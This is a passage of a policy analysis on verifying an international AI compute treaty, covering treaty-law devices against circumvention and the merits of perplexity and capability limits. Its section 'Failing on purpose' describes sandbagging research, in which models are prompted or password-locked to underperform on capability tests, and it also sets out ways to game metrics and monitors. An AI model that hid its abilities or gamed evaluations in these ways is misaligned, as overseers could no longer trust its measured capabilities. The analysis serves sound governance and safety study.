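Many of these choices assume chips that can sign reliable records, and there are good reasons to doubt they will be ready. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system deployed at scale by 2027. They estimate that built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI after a manufacturer starts work. Adding parts to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could undo it more easily.

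Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and use simpler rules. Simpler rules would be the bigger problem here, because a per-job counter is the easiest rule to build and also the easiest to evade by restructuring.

Aarne and Petrie also expect suspicious states to worry about deliberate flaws in a shared chip design, and they mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The states could design the chip jointly, with each side having to justify every choice. They could also use two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the security overhead from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. Both processors would still need a shared enclosure to protect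 the part that compares their outputs, and physical defences are harder to prove correct than software.

The network taps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* would not need a shared chip, but later checks of their evidence would still be needed to show that the declared work was real and lawful. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, though they say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

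Inspectors could begin with measures that don't need new chips, such as lineage totals for declared runs, low review thresholds, random visits and contests. They would have to see far more of each project than a short verdict reveals. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as the compute threshold falls and more actors become able to break the rules.

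## How can a treaty's text reach conduct that keeps to its letter?

Better tests leave less room for restructuring, but some restructured projects will still pass them. When a treaty partner discovers one, its options depend on what the parties wrote down. The Soviet Union kept the SS-19 missile because nothing in the 1972 agreement covered it.

### The general law of treaties

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the default rules for agreements between states. China is a party to it. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it treats much of the convention as customary law.

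Under Article 26, states must perform their treaties in good faith. The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the convention, explained in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* that a state must not evade an obligation "by a merely literal application of the clauses". One of the rulings it relied on, from 1935, concerned Albania, which had closed every private school in the country and argued that this treated the Greek minority like everyone else. The Permanent Court of International Justice disagreed, because the minority depended on its own schools. (Albania had promised equality "in law and in fact", so the judges had words to rely on as well as a principle.)

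Some members of the commission wanted to add a duty not to frustrate a treaty's object and purpose, but the commission left it out because it thought good faith already implied it. Ukraine cited the commission's passage on this to the International Court of Justice in March 2022, arguing that Russia had abused the Genocide Convention by inventing a genocide as grounds for invasion (Live Law, 2022). The Court later decided it had no jurisdiction over this part of the case. Lo Giacco (2024), in *Exercising Discretion Against the General Interest*, calls that a missed opportunity, since the Court has neither clearly accepted nor rejected the idea that a state can act unlawfully by abusing a right.

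A government accused of restructuring would also benefit from tribunals' presumption that treaty parties act honestly, which Cheng explains in *Good Faith in Treaty Relations*. Lo Giacco argues that an accuser who alleges bad faith has to show an intention to harm, not just a failure to act in good faith.

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. This helps when the wording is vague. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't settle where one training run ends and the next begins, so an interpreter could reasonably treat five consecutive jobs on the same weights as one run. Article 31 helps less with numerical limits. If a state trains a student model on an older model's answers using a fifth of the permitted compute, no reading of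 "10^24" puts the student over the limit.

Article 18 applies earlier, barring a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it from defeating the treaty's object and purpose. This matters because the draft treats models older than the agreement more leniently, which gives states a reason to finish large training runs before it takes effect. The commission's version of the article, which Morvay (1967) discusses in *Comments on Art. 15 of the ILC's 1966 Draft Articles*, would have imposed the duty as soon as states agreed to negotiate. Governments dropped that part, so Article 18 would not stop a state from completing a run during the talks.

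The general law is weakest on remedies. Article 60 lets a state suspend a treaty over another party's material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. A state that has defeated the treaty's purpose without violating any provision can argue that Article 60 doesn't apply. Negotiators can remove that defence by including a provision against circumvention.

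### A ban on circumvention

In Article XII of SALT II (the 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner".

The Soviet Union mainly worried that the United States would pass restricted technology, especially for cruise missiles, to its allies. A joint draft from 1975, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had separate articles on circumvention and on transfers, but only the circumvention article survived. In June 1979 the United States assured its NATO allies that this clause would not affect existing cooperation, and described it as merely spelling out a duty that every treaty party already has.

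The US never ratified SALT II, though both governments said they would keep to it, according to Atomic Archive. The main American accusations in later years relied on specific clauses, not Article XII. For example, the treaty allowed each side one new type of light missile, and defined "new" partly as differing from existing missiles by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. The Soviets presented their SS-25 as an upgrade of an older missile. The Reagan administration measured its throw-weight differently and in 1985 called it a violation. The next year Reagan announced that the US would stop observing the limits.

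The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has no general ban on circumvention, only three narrower rules. It would forbid states to break up a cluster so that its parts fall below the registration threshold, or to rotate exempt chips among sites to defeat monitoring. It would also restrict research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the FLOP limits. A state that split a training run into 445 jobs on registered chips, using ordinary checkpoints, might not break any of these rules. The draft's presumption that a violator is trying to build superintelligence wouldn't help, because it applies only after someone has broken a limit.

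### Counting by type

Another clause in SALT II did not depend on intention. The treaty allowed each side 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried inside its silo. If either side had tested a type of launcher with such a missile, every launcher of that type therefore counted toward the limit, whatever it held. Similarly, if either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The Soviets had tested the SS-19 both with one warhead and with several, so every SS-19 counted as a multiple-warhead missile.

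The hardest case concerned two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where silos for older single-warhead missiles closely resembled those for the SS-19. The governments settled it by counting every silo in both fields.

A rule like this is designed to overcount, so the treaty also allowed exemptions. An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type could be left out of the count if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it couldn't do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union was to give 31 tanker aircraft such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

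Counting warheads by missile type lasted longer than the ban on circumvention. The START I treaty of 1991 again assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. New START, in 2010, instead counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors could open a sample to check. Counting by type is therefore most useful when one side cannot look inside, as is the case for a verifier who receives only verdicts.

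### A purpose test beside a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a list with a general ban. Its schedules list toxic chemicals and their ingredients, which states must declare and open to inspection. But the ban covers any toxic chemical, listed or not, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Inspectors can therefore check whether the amount held fits the claimed purpose. A tonne of nerve agent, for example, is too much for a medical laboratory, even if its director says it is for research.

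The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention omitted the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed during the Cold War. In March 2018 attackers used one in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The treaty's general ban already covered that use, but the omission was still serious because declarations and inspections are strictest for chemicals on Schedule 1, as Costanzi Research explains.

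Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding Novichok to the list. Russia objected at first, then agreed after other states accepted its proposal to add further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The members adopted the changes on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. Chemistry World noted that these were the first additions since the convention came into force.

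Chlorine is a closer parallel to compute because it has many ordinary uses. Factories and waterworks need it, so it is on none of the schedules. Investigators found that attackers in Syria had used it as a weapon, which the purpose test made a violation without any change to the schedules.

In both cases, though, investigators applied the test after someone had released the chemical. A treaty meant to prevent a model from being built would need to cover preparations to build it.

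### Split deposits and tax schemes

Domestic law has dealt more often with people who stay just under a legal threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, and some customers split their deposits to avoid the report. Congress made this a crime in itself, and the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who does it "for the purpose of evading" the report. The maximum sentence is five years, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw. The lawyer Combs (2026) explains in *Structuring Transactions to Evade Reporting Requirements* that this is a crime even if the money was lawfully earned.

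A simpler rule requires banks to add together the cash transactions they know one customer has made in a day, which catches crude splitting without anyone having to examine motives. The intent clause covers people who spread deposits over several days or banks.

The intent clause has hindered prosecutions and has also failed to protect some innocent people. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who had paid a casino debt with cheques bought in small amounts from many banks, because prosecutors hadn't shown that he knew splitting the purchases was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year. Tax officials later seized the accounts of small businesses that had deposited less than 10,000 dollars at a time, some of them for innocent reasons. In October 2014 the Internal Revenue Service said it would generally stop such seizures when the money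 was lawfully earned.

Tax law goes further with general anti-avoidance rules, which let authorities cancel the benefit of a scheme that obeys every specific rule but abuses the rules' purpose. A Canadian case, *Deans Knight*, is close to the compute problem because the deal stayed under a numerical threshold. Canadian law restricts a company's use of old losses to reduce its tax after someone new takes control of it, and control means holding most of the votes. In 2008 an investor arranged a deal that gave it most of the practical benefits of control while keeping its votes below half. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2023 that the deal defeated the purpose of the restriction, and disallowed the deductions.

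Such rules also exist between states. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has worried about misuse of tax treaties since its first draft model treaty in 1963, according to an article in *Praxis des Internationalen Steuerrechts*. Its 2017 model treaty lets a government refuse a treaty benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting it would fit the treaty's object and purpose. National courts decide whether a taxpayer's arrangement fails this test, but no such court would have authority over a state accused of evading a compute treaty.

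### A commission for new practices

Drafters can't foresee every way to rearrange a computing job, so a treaty also needs a body to deal with new ones. The Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972, could discuss compliance, "situations which may be considered ambiguous" and possible amendments. It dealt with the Soviet silos described earlier.

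The commission could do little when one side refused to agree. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, but it allowed space-tracking radars anywhere. The Soviets said theirs was for space tracking. The commission never settled the matter, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

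Some proposed AI treaties would set up bodies to review or change their technical rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one proposal under which members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This emergency power would not cover the definition of a training run, which most restructuring exploits. The technical body could only propose a new definition, and either government could veto it.

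### Rules, standards and what a chip can decide

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not exceed 55 miles an hour", from standards, such as "do not drive too fast". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is timing, because lawmakers settle a rule's content before people act and a judge settles a standard's content afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules make sense for conduct that happens often.

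A chip that signs a compliance verdict can only apply a test specified in advance. It can compare a compute total with a limit thousands of times a day, but it can't decide whether a developer split a job "in order to circumvent" the treaty, because that depends on what the developer knew, what else it could have done and why it chose as it did.

The table gives a hypothetical compute clause for each of the six devices and lists the work that clause would leave to chips and to people. None of the clauses comes from a published draft.

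| Device | Hypothetical compute clause | Chips could report | People would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on circumvention | No state may divide, relabel or relocate work to get a model that the limits forbid | Links between jobs and their combined compute | Whether the arrangement got round a limit |
| Counting by type | If a state has trained a large model on one type of cluster, all clusters of that type count as training full time | Wiring and hours of use | Whether a difference, such as slow links, is real |
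| Purpose test | Large training runs are illegal except for listed uses, in amounts that fit those uses | The amount of compute | Whether the amount fits the use |
| Ban on structuring | Splitting a run to avoid a report is a violation even if the total is lawful | Job sizes and shared checkpoints | Why the developer split the run |
| Anti-avoidance rule | If avoiding a limit was a main purpose, the verifier counts the jobs as one | The new total | What the main purposes were |
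| Commission | A joint body may add a new practice to the counting rules | Totals under the revised rule | Whether the practice defeats the limit |

Counting by type requires the least judgement, and the ban on structuring probably requires the most. Suppose ten jobs, each just below 10^22 FLOP, all descend from the same checkpoint. The chips can establish that shared origin, but not whether the developer split the work to avoid a report or because a shared cluster had a time limit. Inspectors would have to decide that from the cluster's settings, the project's plans and interviews with staff. They could use the chips' verdict to choose which jobs to investigate.

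A language model might do some of this by reading a developer's records and giving an opinion about the developer's motives. But both governments would then have to trust the model, and either could test its explanations on a copy of the model until one worked.

Drafters could ban an effect regardless of intent. This works for consecutive jobs, because chips can add up the total compute used across a model's lineage. It works badly for distillation, where a ban would also catch many harmless models. A sensible treaty would therefore set numerical limits where the forbidden effect can be counted and keep a general standard elsewhere.

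Broad standards can also turn into detailed rules over time. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied "creative compliance", the use of legal rules to escape the control those rules were meant to impose. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), they discussed broad principles as a remedy but doubted that the principles would stay broad. Firms want certainty, so they press for guidance, and detailed guidance gives them new rules to work around. A compute commission would face the same pressure whenever an honest operator asked whether a particular set-up was acceptable.

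Judging conduct by a standard is also slow. The *Deans Knight* ruling came 15 years after the deal, and the Soviet admission about the radar took six years. The 445 jobs would take only about 47 days on 1,000 H100s, so a "needs review" answer would have to pause the linked jobs until the inquiry ended. Honest developers would sometimes lose weeks of work.

### Would such clauses invite bad-faith accusations?

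A charge of circumvention is easy to make and hard to disprove, especially when ordinary engineering looks like evasion. A government falling behind in AI could accuse a rival just to get inspectors into the rival's data centres or delay its projects. Scher and colleagues favour numerical caps partly because such caps prevent disputes over what qualitative language means.

Numerical limits didn't prevent such disputes over the 1972 missile agreement, however. Critics accused the Soviet Union of cheating even where the State Department found no violation, and *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* warned that insisting on legalistic defences could be self-defeating. Governments will suspect each other with or without a purpose clause, but the clause at least gives them an agreed question to argue about.

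Drafters could also make the clause harder to abuse by requiring a measurable trigger, such as linked jobs whose combined compute exceeds a limit, before anyone may invoke it. Britain's general anti-avoidance rule instead applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and an independent panel gives an opinion before the tax authority acts. Operators could also ask for a ruling in advance, as taxpayers in Canada can.

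The choice of remedy may matter most. The basic response to a tax scheme is to calculate the tax as if the scheme had failed. A verifier could likewise count the split jobs as one and stop the project if the new total was too high. A government would accept this more easily than a public accusation of cheating, and it would still lose what it had gained by restructuring.

These safeguards work in tax law because a court makes the final decision. Under the draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which needs consensus to order a challenge inspection and probably also to find a violation. Either country could therefore block a case against itself. The other could then rely only on its own intelligence and, as a last resort, the draft's "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes. Any member state could take these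 on credible evidence of a violation, and the council would review them afterwards.

If negotiators added a ban on circumvention to the current draft, one government could end up using force based on its opinion of another's motives. They could avoid this by allowing only a recount and a pause in response to circumvention, and reserving protective actions for breaches of the numerical limits.

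## Would a limit on measured capability be harder to game?

Restructuring works because compute is only a proxy for the abilities governments fear. If a treaty limited a model's abilities directly, a state would gain nothing by splitting or relabelling the jobs that produced it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred such a limit, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute has become a worse guide to ability since they wrote, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue in public about what to measure instead.

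### How far compute has drifted from capability

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Heim and Koessler defended thresholds that year as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but they did not think compute alone should decide what a developer must do.

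Events have supported Hooker's view of fixed numbers. Better algorithms, distillation and heavier use of inference all get more capability out of the same training compute. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws assumed better models would come from bigger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Caputo also saw signs that progress from pre-training was stalling, but it has since sped up again.

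In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, many of them considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Even so, most of that year's Claude models would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Heim and Koessler's filter can still work if lawmakers lower its limit. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, but low limits make a large fleet hard to account for.

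### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different yardstick on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For each token in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

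perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The model's perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty was the same as in a random choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pre-training loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

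Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithms are natural. GPT-4o, from 2024, was at about 0.904. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone.

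In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

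Splitting up training would not help a developer evade a treaty limit on perplexity, because a model trained in 445 slices scores practically the same as one trained in a single run. Perplexity also reflects better pre-training methods, which a FLOP count misses. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4o's figure to 0.70 would have taken about nine years at the earlier pace, but takes 16 months at the later one. A FLOP limit would have to be cut repeatedly to keep up with changes like that, while a perplexity limit could stay the same.

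### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists these figures, in which the score is Anthropic's internal capability index:

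| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's separate index scores o1 and o3 at about 143 and 147, similar to Anthropic's scores, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from Anthropic's choice of tests. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ in pre-training, although they are almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them.

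Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. This is possible because the measure is an average over tokens. A model that gives every token in a 100-token text a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69. If it instead gave two of those tokens a probability of one in a million, the figure would rise to 0.96, worse than GPT-4o's, although the model predicted the other 98 tokens as well as before. A verifier who could see each token's probability would notice something that crude, but the average alone would not reveal it.

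Perplexity also depends on how text is split into tokens. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/4. If the word is one token, the model's perplexity on it is 4. If it is two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, the perplexity is 2, for the same prediction. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Defenders of the proposal replied that adjusting for this is easy. Scoring each character instead of each token would be one way to do it. The parties would also need a shared test text. OpenAI used unpublished text from its own codebase, and since each company measures loss with its own code, only the trends can be compared.

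Kaplan's third worry is that companies limited in pre-training would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the pause to find better training methods. A treaty could restrain the shift to reinforcement learning by keeping a FLOP limit on post-training, provided the limit counted the inference that generates the model's attempts at tasks.

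Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three need tests, which are harder to agree on than a formula.

### Laws that look past compute

The EU's AI Act already treats training compute as evidence of capability. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, but its developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider benchmark results, the size of the model, its training data and the number of users. A student model distilled with very little compute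 could therefore still face the strictest duties.

An early draft of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, included a capability test in its definition of covered models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The second clause would have covered distilled and restructured models without counting their operations. But no publicly known model had used 10^26 operations at the time, so developers had nothing to compare theirs with. Legislators later replaced the clause with a cost test, and the governor vetoed the bill.

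Both provisions rely on an official or a court to settle doubtful cases. The EU's standard also moves with the state of the art, whereas a treaty meant to freeze the state of the art would need a fixed reference. One possibility is to train reference models openly with known amounts of compute, as in the contest described earlier, and ban any model that outperforms the one trained with the maximum allowed compute.

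### Testing a model inside secure hardware

A verifier who receives only a verdict would need the test to run where neither side can see the other's secrets:

1. The hardware checks the model's weights against the fingerprint in its certificate.
2. The verifier supplies encrypted tasks, so that the developer can't prepare the model for them.
3. The model attempts the tasks with an agreed set of tools and an agreed amount of inference.
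4. A program scores the answers and releases only "above" or "below".

The isolated facility that Cankaya proposes for rerunning inference could probably do this before guarantee processors exist. The tests would need little compute. A model with 100 billion weights can read a 10-million-token test text in about eight minutes on eight H100s at half their peak speed. A thousand tasks of a million tokens each would take about 2×10^20 FLOP, or 0.02 percent of the draft treaty's limit.

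A limit on measured capability depends on tests that can become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, once a standard exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 percent without cheating. A fixed cap at 80 percent would still work on such a test, but limits that rise over time would need new tests, and the parties would have to negotiate each one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has also warned that capability evaluations are not on track to fill the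 role that governance plans give them.

A breach of a capability limit might also be discovered too late. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* explains that researchers can predict how pre-training performance improves with scale much better than they can predict particular skills. A verifier would therefore have to test checkpoints during training, and a model could pass one test and be well over the limit by the next. The state would then already have the forbidden weights, and nobody could verify that it had deleted every copy. With a limit on a lineage's total compute, a run can be stopped when it reaches the limit.

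### Failing on purpose

A capability cap gives an evader a reason to make a strong model score badly, whereas companies normally want high scores and the usual worry is that they train on the test questions. The simplest way to lower the score is to test the model under poor conditions, with too little time to reason or without the tools it would have in use. A treaty can address this by fixing the test conditions, though its drafters have to guess how much inference a state would really use.

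Training the model to underperform is harder to deal with. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on tests of harmless ones. They also fine-tuned models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. If a state did this, the test would correctly report a score below the limit, even though the model could do more.

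The best-studied countermeasure to a model hiding its abilities is for the verifier to fine-tune it before testing. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to bring back abilities that researchers had locked behind a password. They warned that the method may be unreliable where nobody can supply good demonstrations, as when a model is better than any human at the task, and those are the models a superintelligence treaty most needs to catch. Few states would also be happy to let a rival retrain their models, even inside a sealed facility.

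A model may also underperform even if no one trained it to. Pachocki expects models in the 0.68 to 0.7 range to be more aware of when they are being evaluated, and current methods of auditing them to become less effective.

### What each limit makes cheap

The ratings below are rough judgements, and no experiment has compared the three kinds of limit directly.

| Way round the limit | FLOP limit | Perplexity limit | Tests of the finished model |
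|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a run into jobs | Cheap, unless the count follows the lineage | No gain | No gain |
| Better pre-training methods | Free | No gain | No gain |
| Distilling from an outside model | Cheap | Cheap | No gain |
| More reinforcement learning | Cheap, unless attempts count | Free | No gain |
| Much more inference per answer | Free | Free | Cheap, unless the test allows as much |
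| Joining several permitted models | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap, unless the verifier tests them together |
| Making the model score badly | No gain | Nearly free | Cheap, unless the verifier can retrain it |
| Never declaring the model | Hard, if the verifier accounts for all chips | Free | Free |

Distillation gets past a perplexity limit because OpenAI's figures are for the base model, before any fine-tuning. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student model would have had the same score as the Qwen model it started from, even though it is much better at mathematics.

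The last row is the strongest argument for keeping a compute rule. A test works only on a model that somebody hands over, and accounting for chips is the main way to learn that another model might exist. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, would rather cap compute for a different reason. Under a capability limit, developers would keep accumulating better training methods, and a rival who stole them could suddenly end the pause. Stein-Perlman also considers perplexity very easy to game, though Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be even easier.

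A treaty that limited both compute and measured capability would have to say how the two limits combine. If it banned only models that exceeded both, an evader would need to get around only the easier one. If it banned models that exceeded either, an evader would have to get around both, but the treaty would also ban more honest projects.

Declared compute and measured capability can also be checked against each other. Suppose reference models show roughly what score to expect from 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. A model declared at 10^22 FLOP that scores like the 10^24 reference was probably trained with help from a teacher model or undeclared chips. If a model declared at 9×10^23 FLOP scores like the 10^22 reference, its developer may be hiding its abilities. A cheating state would have to make its model underperform by about the right amount to escape both checks. Honest developers would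 sometimes fail them too, since some teams find more efficient methods and some large runs go badly. A mismatch should therefore lead to a "needs review" result, not a finding of cheating.
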